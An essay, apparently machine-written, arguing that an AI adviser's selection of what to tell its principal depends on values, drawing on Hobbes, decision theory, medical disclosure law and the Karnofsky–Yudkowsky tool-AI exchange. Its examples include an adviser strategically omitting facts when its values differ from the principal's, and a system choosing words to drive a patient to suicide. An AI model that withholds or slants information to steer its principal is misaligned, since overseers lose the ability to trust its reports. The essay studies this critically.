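# Why good counsel may depend on the adviser's own values

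## What the argument about advisers and values claims

Much work on AI safety aims to build systems that do what a particular person or body, called the principal, wants. The principal gives the system instructions and receives any advice it offers. A system is intent-aligned if it tries to do what its principal wants, and an obedient AI reliably does what its principal intends, whatever the merit of the instruction. A system is value-aligned if it has good values, or values it shares with humanity, and does not only obey a principal. A system can have either kind of alignment without the other. An obedient AI with a cruel principal does cruel things competently, and a value-aligned AI might decline an order that its principal had every right to give.

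An obedient AI carries out foolish instructions as faithfully as sensible ones, so some researchers propose adding an AI adviser that informs or counsels the principal but leaves the decision to them. They hope that people will keep control of powerful systems and use that control better. The objection is that no adviser can mention everything, and choosing what to mention requires judging that some things matter more than others. If that judgment is the adviser's own, the arrangement's safety depends on the adviser's values, whereas obedience was attractive because it seemed to make the machine's values irrelevant.

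### Obedient systems and mistaken principals

The case for obedience starts from the fact that nobody knows how to specify human values precisely enough for a machine to act on them unsupervised. Seth Herd, in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, therefore prefers instruction-following as the goal for the first artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with roughly the intellectual range of a human being), and expects developers to choose it anyway. He compares such a system to a good employee who, when first asked to prepare some reports, confirms which reports, where the information will come from and when the work will be done. The employee does not raise one product's sales by cutting into another's, or arrange a holiday for the boss without asking, even when quite sure that the boss longs for one. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility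 as a Singular Target*, similarly argue for a system whose overriding objective is to empower designated human principals to guide, correct and control it.

Herd's employee understands what the boss meant, which addresses an older worry about a machine that grants a wish literally and ruins the person who made it. But the boss may still be wrong. In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, Herd counts this among the largest problems with instruction-following, because the instructions themselves may be "foolish, accidentally catastrophic, or deliberately malicious".

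An adviser can do little about malice, since good counsel would only make a malicious principal better at doing harm. Advice is more likely to prevent harm that comes from folly or accident. An official may believe something false, forget a consequence, overlook an option, or misjudge what he would want on reflection, and an adviser could point out any of these mistakes before the official issues an instruction.

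Another remedy is to give AI teammates room for "intelligent disobedience". Mirsky (2025) proposes this in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, objecting that most cooperative AI systems follow human instructions rigidly even when doing so is counterproductive or unsafe. This would move part of the decision to the machine, whereas an AI adviser formally leaves all of it with the human.

### The proposal for AI advisers

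Chris Leong has done more than most to promote the idea. ERA, a research fellowship, lists his project as "The Case for Wise AI Advisors" in *Our Summer 2025 Fellows* (2025). His series of posts *Wise AI Wednesdays* contrasts such advisers with agents that act directly in the world. His argument for them is based on who gains from each technology. In *Some Preliminary Notes on the Promise of a Wisdom Explosion*, he reasons that raw AI capability favours reckless actors, because they gain resources by racing ahead while careful actors need time to work out how to act well. He adds that capability spreads, which forces everyone to race.

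Leong thinks reckless people are less likely to want technology that makes its users wiser, or to know what to do with it. If they did get hold of it, it might show them their own foolishness, and they might then delete the system, hand it to someone more responsible, or become more responsible themselves. Leong has only outlined this argument, which he means to develop, and he offers no evidence yet that advice affects reckless people in this way. He also deliberately leaves "wisdom" loosely defined. Some of the tools he suggests in *Potentially useful projects* are much more modest, such as a checker that catches egregiously bad decisions before anyone finalises them and a bot that warns people about social media posts they are likely to regret by their own values.

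In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Ben Goldhaber extends the proposal by imagining advisers for every citizen and every government. He argues that they would warn those they advise against an intelligence explosion (a runaway acceleration in which AI systems build ever more capable AI systems) if and only if it really was dangerous, and that humanity could coordinate around the warning. His argument assumes three things: people trust the advisers, the advisers deserve that trust because they have reliable ways of finding out what is true, and the advisers share enough common ground to trust one another's reasoning. He insists that nobody should build them to push a particular policy.

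*Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* gives a shorter version of the idea, in which AI systems would notice that an intelligence explosion was likely, recognise its importance, and advise against it. The paper presumes that these AIs are "somewhat aligned". That condition matters most for recognising the explosion's importance, because a system could forecast the acceleration correctly and classify it only as economic growth.

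If the advisers are good, a great deal could depend on them. Forethought's *The importance of AI character* presents a thought experiment in which AIs are the closest confidants of Churchill when he refused to negotiate with Hitler after the fall of France, or of Deng Xiaoping when he pushed through market reforms against fierce internal opposition. Such advisers could easily have changed what those leaders did without giving an order.

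The advocates acknowledge part of the problem. Goldhaber lists ideological bias among the reasons for scepticism, and notes that the companies building the systems have an incentive to nudge their advice away from concern about catastrophe. He also lists sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they already believe. Leong, in *An Overview of “Obvious” Approaches to Training Wise AI Advisors*, concedes that wisdom is highly contested and that it is very easy to impose assumptions on a situation without noticing. He favours training imitations of people whom a laboratory considers wise. He grants that choosing these people is subjective, but would rather make the subjectivity visible and let different users choose different figures.

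### Counsel and its neighbours

Thomas Hobbes begins chapter 25 of *Leviathan* (1651), on counsel, by distinguishing it from command. Someone who commands says "do this" and gives no reason beyond his own will, so Hobbes infers that a command aims at the speaker's benefit. Someone who counsels may also say "do this", but gives reasons based on the hearer's benefit. Hobbes concludes that no one is obliged to follow counsel, since the harm of ignoring it falls on the hearer.

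Hobbes defines counsel by what the counsellor professes, whatever he secretly intends, so self-serving advice can still count as counsel. He therefore sets separate conditions for being a good counsellor, the first of which is that the counsellor's ends and interest must not be inconsistent with those of the person he counsels. He compares a ruler's counsellors to a private man's memory and reasoning, but notes that counsellors often have private ends that make their advice suspect, whereas the things a man observes with his own senses have no passions or interests.

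Hobbes was thinking of courtiers with estates and families. An AI adviser has neither, but it may well have ends in a thinner sense, namely whatever its training has disposed it to promote. Hobbes's condition is also fairly undemanding. The counsellor's ends must not conflict with those of the person being advised, but they need not be the same or be good. He also requires the counsellor to make the consequences of the action plain to the person deciding, as briefly as the evidence allows, but this requirement doesn't specify which consequences to present.

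Counsel gives a person reasons for or against a course of action, based on that person's own good, and leaves them free to ignore those reasons. It can include a recommendation of one option, but need not. *Roles for scientists in policymaking* (Roussos 2023) describes four roles, distinguished by the policy scholar Roger Pielke Jr, that help to separate counsel from similar activities. In Pielke's example, a person is choosing a restaurant. A "Pure Scientist" hands over research on nutrition, and a "Science Arbiter" answers a specific question, such as where to find the nearest vegan restaurant. Both supply plain information. An "Issue Advocate" argues for a particular restaurant or type of food. An "Honest Broker" describes all the relevant restaurants and adds whatever helps the person decide between them, but recommends none. The broker gives a limited form of counsel, though someone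 still has to decide what is relevant and what helps.

Manipulation influences the principal in a way that would stop working if the principal saw it clearly. Hobbes describes something similar, which he calls exhortation. This is counsel that is pressed vehemently, plays on the hearer's passions, and aims at the speaker's own good. Manipulation does not require false statements. Liora Salter, whose study of regulatory standards Roussos also discusses, puts the strategic omission of key facts in the same category as falsified data. Honest advisers omit things too, and a transcript of the conversation may not be enough to distinguish them from manipulative ones. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) asks how AI can strengthen people's ability to act decisively while they remain self-governing. Manipulation defeats that aim even when it leads to the right decision, because a principal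 who was tricked into the decision was not self-governing.

### The flood case

Roussos describes a case about human scientists that needs little change to fit an AI adviser. A river is rising above a village. Water specialists have framed their warning to the local authority around the village, where people may be hurt or lose their property. The authority can keep the village dry by diverting the floodwater onto nearby farmland, but this would drown the fields. In the adapted version, the authority has little time and asks an AI adviser how to protect the village. Nobody has asked about the farmers, who are not present.

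An obedient AI with no advisory role would wait for the order and then divert the water, but the adviser has to decide what to say before the order comes. It has far more information than it can usefully pass on, including the likely depth of water in each street, what is growing in the fields, which animals are there and who owns them, and the state of the roads. It could answer only the question the authority asked, or it could also mention the crops and livestock, and everything it said would be true either way.

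In Roussos's version, starting from harm to the village may obscure the harm to farmland and livestock, and a scientist who does not value agriculture may not think to mention it. Such a scientist tells no lies and would pass Hobbes's test for conflicting interests, because they have nothing to gain from the farmers' loss.

### The argument in six steps

The objection to relying on an adviser runs as follows.

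1. An adviser cannot say everything, so it selects.
2. It must select by importance.
3. Importance depends on values.
4. The principal does not fully supply those values.
5. So the adviser supplies them.
6. So the arrangement is only as safe as the adviser's values are good.

Claim (1), that advisers select what to include, is hard to dispute. Roussos points out that a description with too little detail leaves out features that should have prompted thought, while one with too much confuses or overwhelms the decision-maker. Faster machines do not remove the need to select, because even if a system could print a million true sentences in a second, officials might have only one evening to read them.

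Selecting facts by importance (2) rules out choosing them at random or in the order they were found. It also rules out choosing by probability alone, which would put near-certainties that nobody cares about ahead of a small risk of drowning.

The argument's most philosophically important claim is that importance depends on values (3). A value judgment is a judgment that something is good, bad, important or worth a sacrifice, rather than a judgment of fact. The depth of the water in a field is a fact. Whether that depth matters depends on whether somebody cares about the crop, the farmer or next year's food, so measuring the water further can't establish it. Anyone who thinks an adviser can supply purely neutral information will want to reject this claim.

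Whether principals supply the missing values (4) is partly an empirical question. Roussos asks how a policymaker could know what to ask an adviser who only answers questions if no one has raised the issue yet. The flood authority asked about the village because the specialists had warned it about the danger there. The natural reply is that a principal can state its priorities in advance and have the adviser apply them.

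The inference to (5), that the adviser supplies the values, has a gap. If the principal does not provide the values, something else must, but that could be a statute that protects landowners, the company that trained the system, or a public consultation, which Roussos suggests as one source of values for human scientists. The inference is valid if "supplies" means only that the adviser applies the missing values to the case, wherever they came from, but not if the values have to originate with the adviser.

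The last step (6) adds a claim about safety, which assumes that the principal acts on what it is told and cannot easily find out what it has not been told. A principal depends less on any one adviser if it has several independent ones, or if an angry farmer can phone it directly.

### Three readings of the conclusion

How much the argument establishes depends on what "the adviser's values" means. On the weak reading, advice needs some evaluative standard, such as "threats to life first, then property", which could be written on a card on the control room wall. This is hard to deny, but it does little to weaken the adviser proposal, because Leong could accept it and then ask which standard to use.

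On the middle reading, a good adviser needs an accurate model of the principal's values and a motive to apply it. This reading relies on a distinction between modelled values, which are someone else's and which the adviser represents and applies, and held values, which move the adviser itself. Suppose the flood authority answers to the farmers as well as the villagers, and would be dismayed to learn afterwards what it had ruined. An adviser with a good model of the authority knows this and speaks up, whether or not it cares about cows itself. This is close to intent alignment, but following an instruction requires knowing what the principal meant, while advising well also requires knowing what the principal would care about but has not thought to mention. The motive matters too, since an adviser could model the authority perfectly and use the model to flatter the authority.

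On the strong reading, the adviser needs good values of its own. If the officials cared nothing for the farmers, an adviser guided by a faithful model of them would have no reason to mention the fields and would keep quiet. If it ought to speak, it needs a motive other than its principal's values. Leong's hope that an adviser could bring a reckless principal to its senses seems to require such a motive, unless recklessness is always a failure to see what one already cares about. A developer who chose obedience to avoid the problem of giving a machine good values would then face that problem again with the adviser.

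The middle and strong readings are easy to confuse, as an exchange in the comments on Herd's essay about the problems of instruction-following shows. A commenter argued that an AI must weigh how its user's requests would affect other people, that this requires it to understand human values and apply them well, and that developers therefore need value alignment. Herd agreed that thinking through possible harms takes a good grasp of human values. He replied that he had not thought of this as value alignment because he assumed developers would rank following instructions above the system's moral strictures. Both want a system that understands what people value, but they have not settled how that understanding should affect what the system does when its principal wants something else.

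## Deciding which consequences to mention

In the flood case, the authority asked only how to protect the village, so the adviser must decide whether to mention the farmland. According to the third step of the argument, the adviser can't decide this without relying on values. Decision theory, the formal study of choice under uncertainty, is a good way to test that claim because it represents beliefs and values as separate numbers, so one can change while the other stays fixed.

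### The decision table

Decision theorists represent a choice as a table. Each row is an option open to the decision-maker, and each column is a state, a way the world might be that affects how the options turn out. Each cell holds the consequence of taking that option in that state. The decision-maker gives every state a probability and every consequence a utility, a number for how desirable it is. The standard rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of its utilities weighted by the states' probabilities.

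Suppose that leaving the river alone does 10 units of harm to the village, by the authority's measure. Diverting the water saves the village but does either 4 or 20 units of harm to the farmland, depending on what is in the fields, and the two amounts are equally likely.

| Option | Light farm loss | Heavy farm loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the river alone | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Divert, counting farmland in full | 4 | 20 | 12 |
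| Divert, counting farmland at one fifth | 0.8 | 4 | 2.4 |

Two authorities can agree completely about the water, the crops and the odds, and still have reason to act differently. If one gives farmland losses full weight, it should let the village flood, while one that gives them a fifth of that weight should divert the water.

Filling in a table like this is much harder than reading it. Roussos uses the example of replacing the Thames Barrier, the movable gates that protect London against a flood with roughly a 1% chance of happening in any year. Scientists first have to find how far the sea must rise before the present gates fall below that standard (he supposes 30 centimetres) and estimate how likely various rises are. If they expect a rise of 70 to 90 centimetres, the table gets dividing lines at 70 and 90 as well as at 30. Officials can then look for replacements. If a cheaper barrier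 works for rises of up to 70 centimetres and a more expensive one works for larger rises, the line at 90 no longer affects the choice, so they can drop it. The officials alternate between examining the options and revising the table until it is good enough to use.

The 30 centimetres measures when the gates stop meeting a safety standard that somebody chose. A stricter standard would lower the line and change the table's columns, so a value judgment has shaped the list of states before anyone assigns a utility.

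According to Roussos, scientists contribute to every part of the decision table. They help to frame the decision, identify states, suggest policies, work out consequences and assign probabilities. They also contribute to the utilities, by answering questions that officials must settle before the officials judge how good an outcome would be. The familiar picture of a neutral adviser, who only describes the possible states and their probabilities, leaves out most of this work.

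No usable table contains every consequence. The statistician L. J. Savage distinguished a "grand-world" decision, which includes every relevant consequence at the finest level of detail, from the coarser "small-world" decision that people can manage. Roussos says that policymakers must eventually settle on a small world, knowing that it misrepresents their real problem. This means that someone leaves out consequences before any calculation begins.

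### Raising an issue

The authority can't weigh the farmland until someone has put it in the table. Roussos thinks that raising any issue presumably involves value judgments. A climate scientist who wants officials to act has to report that greenhouse gases warm the planet and also judge that the warming will harm people, animals or the environment. Scientists with different values will therefore raise different problems.

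His remark that a scientist who does not value agriculture may never mention it applies the same thought to consequences. He requires only that the scientist judge a consequence to be potentially valuable. The remark is about psychology, not logic, since a scientist with no feeling for farming could still mention the fields after noticing that farmers care about them, or because a checklist includes them. But the scientist needs some standard, their own or another person's, by which drowned crops count as a loss and a change in the colour of the floodwater does not.

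An AI adviser with the land register in its memory is unlikely to forget that the fields exist. But it could still rank them below forty other items, and an official who reads only the first ten couldn't tell whether the adviser had forgotten the fields or ranked them low.

Human committees have left out consequences in the same way. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the UK's vaccine committee, the JCVI, advised on vaccinating adolescents. *On elephants and octopuses*, a paper on pluralistic policy advice, reports that the committee considered only the direct health benefits to the adolescents. It ignored the benefit of not having to self-isolate after an infection and the effect on transmission. The paper treats this as a normative choice about which benefits to count, and adds that the committee was guided by the medical principle "do no harm" when it assessed the risks. Ministers did not follow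 the advice. They could supply the missing considerations themselves because, by that point in the pandemic, they already knew about isolation and transmission. The flood authority could not do the same if it didn't know what was in the fields.

The JCVI's members may have cared about missed schooling but had their attention drawn elsewhere by their profession and remit. Roussos reports something similar about SAGE, the British government's scientific advisory group for emergencies. Its members were almost all epidemiologists, medical professionals and biomedical scientists, and at first they discussed only the physical harm that Covid-19 caused. One remedy he suggests is a more diverse group of advisers, who would together share the concerns of more of the people affected. That would make the farmers less dependent on one adviser's sympathies, although somebody would still have to choose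 the group's members.

### What a fact is worth

Once a consequence is in the table, the adviser can ask how useful it would be to learn more about it. Decision theorists measure this by the value of information, which *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (2011) explains as a comparison. Take the expected utility of the best choice after learning the fact, and subtract the expected utility of the best choice without it. In symbols, with *a* for options, *s* for states, *p* for probability and *U* for utility, and assuming that the fact reveals the state exactly:

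value of information = Σₛ p(s) · maxₐ U(a, s) − maxₐ Σₛ p(s) · U(a, s)

The first term averages the results of choosing the best option separately in each state. The second uses a single option chosen for all the states together.

If the authority that counts farmland in full doesn't know what is in the fields, its best choice is to leave the river alone and lose 10. If it finds out first, it will divert the river when the farm loss is light, losing 4, and leave it alone when the farm loss is heavy, losing 10. Its expected loss falls to 7, so knowing what is in the fields is worth 3.

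If farmland counts at one fifth, the loss from diverting is 0.8 or 4, well below 10 in either case. The authority would divert regardless of what it learned about the fields, so learning what they contain is worth 0. An adviser that counted farmland this way could make no errors in its calculations and still conclude that the contents of the fields were not worth mentioning.

The fact has some value whenever the authority counts farmland at more than half and less than two and a half times its face value. Below that range the authority always diverts, and above it the authority never does, because even the light loss of 4 then counts for more than 10. So an authority that cares a great deal about farming has as little use for the fact as one that barely cares. The fact is worth most, about 3.3, at a weight of five sixths, where an uninformed authority would be indifferent between the two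 options.

For someone deciding by their own utilities, the value of information is never negative. *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (2013) explains this in terms of the table, where the best entries from each column always add up to at least as much as the best single row. The philosopher and statistician I. J. Good published a general proof in 1967, though Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea back to an article Hosiasson published in 1931. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that the result can fail when a person's choice changes how likely the states are, as in games against an opponent who reacts. The result holds in the flood case because the river does not react to the person's choice.

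A value of 0 also applies only to the decision being considered. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) studies how the value of information changes when a person faces a further choice. If the authority must also decide how much money to set aside for compensation, it has a reason to learn the size of the farm loss even if it would divert regardless. An adviser that considered only the diversion would miss this reason.

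### When a risk deserves a warning

Mentioning a consequence also takes up the listener's attention. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (2013) values an alert to a computer user at its expected benefit minus the expected harm of interrupting, which depends on what the user is concentrating on at the time. The system cannot observe this directly, so it estimates the probabilities of different states of attention from the available evidence and uses them to average the harm. An interruption disrupts an official who is on the phone arranging an evacuation more than it disrupts one who is waiting for news.

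A simple rule for an adviser is to mention a risk when its probability times the loss exceeds the value of the attention it takes up. For example, there might be a 1% chance that the diverted water will burst a pesticide store and ruin the valley's soil for a generation, and the attention needed to hear about this might be worth 2 to the officials. Two advisers that accept this probability and follow this rule can still disagree about whether to mention the risk. An adviser that counts farmland in full puts the loss at 500, so the expected loss is 5 and it mentions the risk. An adviser that counts farmland at one fifth puts the loss at 100, so the expected loss is 1 and it doesn't mention the risk.

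With these figures, the threshold is a loss of 200, but the 2 on the other side of the comparison also depends partly on values. It represents the value of the officials' attention, which depends largely on what else they could do with it. If they would otherwise spend those minutes checking on the residents of a care home, that value depends on how much the residents matter.

The rule also ignores attitudes to risk. Roussos points out that two scientists can agree on all the facts about a problem and still differ over how worrying it is, because one is more averse to uncertainty. Someone who dreads a ruined valley out of proportion to the expected loss might want to hear about the 1% chance even when the loss is only 100. Roussos counts these attitudes as values, not beliefs, and notes that ethicists disagree about which attitude a policymaker should take on behalf of a population.

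The simple rule would also have the adviser report terrible risks that nobody can do anything about. A better rule is to mention a fact when its value of information exceeds the value of the attention it takes up. If that attention is worth 2, the adviser should tell the authority about the fields when the fact is worth 3 and stay silent when it is worth 0. The fact is worth telling at any weight between 0.7 and 1.5.

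That range offers some reassurance to supporters of AI advisers. An adviser that counted farmland at 0.8 would mention exactly the consequences that an authority that counted it at 1.3 would want to hear about. Their considerable disagreement about farming would not make the advice worse. So the adviser needs to be roughly right about what matters, and an error causes trouble only if it moves the weight across a threshold. But when the adviser doesn't mention a consequence, the official cannot tell whether such an error is the reason.

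### What doctors must tell patients

Doctors also know more than they can tell a patient, and patients sometimes sue when they suffer a harm that nobody mentioned as a risk, so courts have had to decide which facts an adviser must volunteer. They have used three main standards, which differ in whose view of what is important they apply.

The English Bolam standard relies on the medical profession's judgment. MDDUS's *Not the man on the Clapham omnibus* describes a car salesman with severe recurrent depression who agreed to electroconvulsive therapy, which induces a seizure. As was common at the hospital, he received no muscle relaxant and nobody restrained him, and he fractured his pelvis. He sued, alleging, among other things, that the doctor had not warned him of the risks. In 1957 the judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of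 doctors accepts as proper.

The judge Lord Diplock applied this test to warnings in the 1985 case of Sidaway. He reasoned that mentioning a risk, if it had any effect, could only put the patient off treatment that experts considered to be in the patient's interest. This assumes that the patient's medical interest should prevail, which a patient might well dispute. Lord Diplock accepted that a patient who asked questions would get answers. The UK Supreme Court later called this a reversal of logic, because the patients who know least about a risk are the least able to ask about it. Roussos has the same worry about officials who must ask the right question before a scientist will help.

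The D.C. Circuit's *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972) relies instead on what a reasonable patient would want to know. A surgeon recommended removing part of a vertebra from a nineteen-year-old FBI clerk with back pain. He put the risk of paralysis at about 1%, which he called very slight, and did not mention it. He thought that mentioning it might deter patients from surgery they needed, or upset them enough to spoil the result. The day after the operation, the clerk fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he was paralysed from the waist down. The cause remained in dispute, and the appeal court ordered a new trial.

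The court declined to require full disclosure, since no doctor could discuss every remote risk. It held that a doctor must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant when deciding. Even a very small chance of death or serious disablement might qualify. The judges admitted that the best rule for patients would cover whatever the individual patient considered significant, but they rejected it because they thought it unfair to make doctors guess at views they could hardly know.

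The UK Supreme Court gave more weight to the individual patient in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, was expecting a large baby. Diabetic mothers had a 9 to 10% risk of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's shoulders are too wide to pass through the mother's pelvis. Her obstetrician did not tell her about this risk, although Montgomery had said more than once that she was worried about the baby's size. The baby's shoulder got stuck, and the lack of oxygen left him with cerebral palsy.

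The obstetrician gave two reasons for her silence. The first was that she thought the risk of grave injury to the baby was very small. This was a claim about probability, and it was broadly correct, since the chance of nerve injury in the arm was around 1 in 500 and the chance of cerebral palsy or death was smaller still. She also believed that any diabetic patient who heard about shoulder dystocia would ask for a caesarean, and that caesareans were not in mothers' interests. Lady Hale, one of the judges, said this looked like a belief that vaginal delivery was somehow morally preferable, rather than a purely medical judgment.

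The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and of reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably find it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. The second part comes from an Australian case about a patient who was already blind in one eye, so a risk to the other mattered far more to her than it would to most people. The judges added that whether a risk is material depends on its effect on the patient's life, the available alternatives, and how much the patient wants the benefit of the treatment, as well as its probability. They also cited an earlier case about a 1% risk of brain damage to a baby, in which the judge said that doctor and patient might reasonably disagree about whether that risk was substantial.

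In the flood case, the Bolam standard would require the adviser to say what responsible flood engineers normally say, which might be nothing about crops. The Canterbury standard would require it to say what a reasonable authority would want to know. The UK Supreme Court's test also requires this, plus anything the adviser should know this particular authority cares about. Officials who cared nothing for farmers would therefore still hear about the fields if a reasonable authority would think them significant, because that requirement is based on a reasonable authority's values rather than the adviser's or the officials' own.

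The comparison with patients is limited because courts base the duty to inform a patient on her right to decide about her own body, while the flood authority is deciding about other people's fields. If anyone has a comparable right to a warning, it is the farmers, and they are not the ones receiving the advice. Courts also apply the legal standard only after the fact. As the D.C. Circuit acknowledged, the doctor first decides what to say, and a patient has no claim unless the undisclosed risk causes harm.

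In both of the later cases the doctor kept quiet because the information might have changed the patient's mind. By the logic of the value of information, that is the reason to mention a fact. The flood example shows how a well-meaning adviser could do the same as the doctor. Suppose the authority counts farmland in full but the adviser counts it three times over. The adviser then scores diversion as a loss of 12 if the farm damage is light and 60 if it is heavy. Leaving the river alone scores 10, so the adviser prefers that either way. An uninformed authority will leave the river alone, but an informed one will divert it when the farm damage is light. The adviser therefore expects disclosure to raise the average loss from 10 to 11, and has a reason to say nothing about the farms. Good's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers people who use evidence for their own ends, and here the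 adviser scores the outcome by different values from the authority's.

### Whether relevance is a matter of fact

A critic could accept all these calculations and still reject the third step, arguing that relevance is a matter of fact. On this view, whether a fact would change the best choice has a right answer, and an adviser that gets it wrong has miscalculated.

This is correct once there is a utility function. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* defines the value of information only for a given decision problem, which it defines as a utility function over actions and states. Learning about the fields is in fact worth 3 if farmland gets full weight and 0 if it gets one fifth. But the argument is about where that weight comes from, which a survey of the fields can't show.

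Courts handle materiality in much the same way. The D.C. Circuit held that a jury needs medical experts to identify the risks of a treatment, but not to decide whether a risk was material. If reasonable people could disagree about materiality, the question goes to whoever decides the facts, usually the jury. A jury can treat it as a factual question because the law already requires jurors to judge by what a reasonable patient would think, but choosing that standard over the medical profession's was not itself a finding of fact.

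A better reply for the critic is that the values of the authority's officials are also facts, which the adviser can infer or learn from a list of priorities. The adviser could then choose which consequences to mention on entirely factual grounds, although the choice would still depend on the officials' values. This reply in effect accepts the middle reading of the conclusion, on which a good adviser needs an accurate model of the principal and a motive to apply it.

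It also assumes that the officials have a settled weight for the adviser to discover. Officials who have never had to choose between a village and a farm may have only a vague sense that both matter. *Can free evidence be bad?* examines people whose beliefs or desires are imprecise in this way and finds that, on plausible theories of how they should choose, Good's result no longer holds in general. Their adviser therefore can't rely on the principle that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation.

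The weight people give a consequence may also change as they learn. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* models people who refine their values as well as their beliefs. An official who gives farmland a weight of one fifth might reconsider after hearing that one family has worked those fields for a century and has nowhere to move its animals. But at the official's current weight that information is worth 0, so an adviser that follows the formula won't mention it, and the official will have no reason to reconsider.

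## Deciding which options to put forward

So far the flood authority has had two options, leaving the river alone or diverting it, and the adviser has only had to decide what to say about them. But somebody first had to think of diverting the river. A thorough survey of the valley would eventually find everything the water could ruin, but people have to invent plans or search for them. There are too many possible plans for anyone to examine them all.

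Suppose the authority has twenty measures to choose from, such as laying sandbags in a particular street or opening a particular sluice. If it can use or skip each one, it has just over a million possible plans. If each measure could also start at any of twelve different hours, the number rises to about 2 × 10²². A computer that checked a billion plans a second would need about 600,000 years to check them all.

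A planner therefore needs a quick way to guess which plans deserve a closer look. A route-finding method called A* search, for example, builds routes piece by piece. It adds the distance covered so far to an estimate of the distance left, such as the length of a straight line to the destination, and extends whichever route has the lowest total. On a road map, geometry is enough to make this estimate, but how promising an unfinished flood plan looks depends on what the planner counts as harm, so its values affect which plans it finishes.

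Suppose the authority could spend two hours moving the farm animals and then divert the river. The delay would do 2 units of harm to the village, but the average farm loss would fall from 12 to 5. An authority that counts farmland in full would put the total at 7, which is better than leaving the river alone (10) or diverting at once (12). An adviser that counts farmland at one fifth would put the total at 3, slightly worse than the 2.4 for diverting at once. If this adviser reports only its favourite plan, the authority will hear about immediate diversion, reject it, and leave the river alone, losing 10 instead of 7.

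People often discover an omitted consequence eventually, because the fields flood and the farmers complain. An omitted option is harder to discover, because the officials would look at the flooded village and believe they had chosen the least bad option.

### Karnofsky's tool AI

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, reviewed the Singularity Institute, a charity that worked on aligning the goals of advanced AI with what humans want. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), he complained that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ignore it or change the settings.

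On Karnofsky's account, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would do best by some measure. An agent then carries out that action, whereas a tool summarises the calculation for the user, including the action's likely results and other actions that score well. He argued that a tool has no reason to deceive anyone, because it isn't instructed to maximise anything through what it displays.

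A year earlier, Karnofsky had discussed his sketch of such a program by email with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). The program first builds a utility function from the user's input, then works through a fixed list of all possible actions. For each action, it predicts the outcome from a fixed body of data, scores that outcome with the utility function, and stores the action if it scores higher than the best so far. Finally, it reports the best action, broken down into parts, with predictions for different times and conditions.

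Karnofsky thought only the prediction step would need abilities beyond those of existing people and computers. He said the first step required only a human-level understanding of what the speaker wants. When he asked Tallinn which step worried him, Tallinn also chose prediction.

The first step matters more for the argument about advisers. Someone who wants a route gives nearly all the necessary information by typing in two addresses, since most drivers prefer a shorter journey. An official who types "protect the village" hasn't specified how bad it would be if a herd of cows drowned, so the program has to assign a value to the herd before it can score any plan. Even if the tool has no desires of its own, then, it needs a model of the user's values, which is the middle reading of the argument's conclusion. In the emails, Karnofsky and Tallinn agreed that the tool would be dangerous in the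 wrong hands, but Karnofsky thought it would be safe with a well-meaning user who accepted checks from other people.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2012), replying for the institute in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, pointed out that Google Maps doesn't check every route, and that no program could check every possible action. Even in a puzzle with fixed rules, such as Rubik's Cube, someone who can work out exactly where a series of turns leads may not know how to find a short solution. A planner's answer will therefore depend both on the utility function and on what kinds of answer its search finds easily.

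He called four components "magical", meaning only that nobody had explained how they would work. They were a grasp of the user's utility function, a model of the world, a planner that finds a good action without trying every possible one, and a way of explaining the result to the user. Explaining the result is hard because the reasons for a plan may be too complicated for people to follow. If someone asks a chess computer why it recommends moving a pawn, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations.

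Yudkowsky also borrowed an example from a commenter, Viliam_Bur. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system tells her that she will die soon whatever she does, and that its report is 99.999% reliable. It has predicted that she will kill herself when she hears this, which would end the disease at no cost, so the plan gets a perfect score.

One mistake here is that the system left the patient's wish to live out of her utility function. Another is that it chose its words for their effect on her. Karnofsky's program, as he wrote it, would not make the second mistake, because it scores the actions it recommends, not its own reports. But a program can't display every prediction, so it needs a standard for choosing which to show. Yudkowsky argued that each obvious standard has its own danger. A system that aims only for accurate beliefs may tell the patient a truth that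 leads to disaster, while one that aims only for good outcomes may tell her a useful lie. He did not claim that any particular failure was certain.

Building the world model is an engineering problem, since the floodwater's path doesn't depend on what anyone cares about. Understanding the utility function also takes engineering skill, but the system has to get a set of values right. The planner and the explanation involve both engineering and values. Engineering can make a search faster or a chess analysis readable, but deciding which half-built plans to abandon and which predictions to display depends on what matters to the user.

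Yudkowsky mainly wanted to show that building a safe tool would take much the same expertise as building a safe agent. Someone could reject this engineering claim and still accept that every planner needs a standard of value.

The exchange only partly applies to language models, the systems behind today's AI assistants. A language model learns to continue human writing, and developers then train it further on judgments about which answers are better. It has no code that builds a utility function and no list of all possible actions. It usually understands ordinary requests well, and would probably assume that a patient who wants a cheap cure also wants to survive.

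Yudkowsky's point about search still applies to language models. When an official asks one how to protect a village, it offers the options that its training has made likely. Its training therefore acts as a measure of which options are promising, but nobody wrote that measure down, so the official can't look up how much weight it gives to farmland. The official could at least have inspected the utility function in Karnofsky's program. Some models compare several plans before they answer, but they still have to generate those plans first.

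Tools have also proved easy to turn into agents. In the emails, Karnofsky and Tallinn discussed how someone could do this by adding a loop that asks the tool for the best action and then performs it. Karnofsky accepted that this was probably easy. Developers now routinely use the same language model to answer questions in a chat window and, inside such a loop, to edit files and send messages.

### Offering several options

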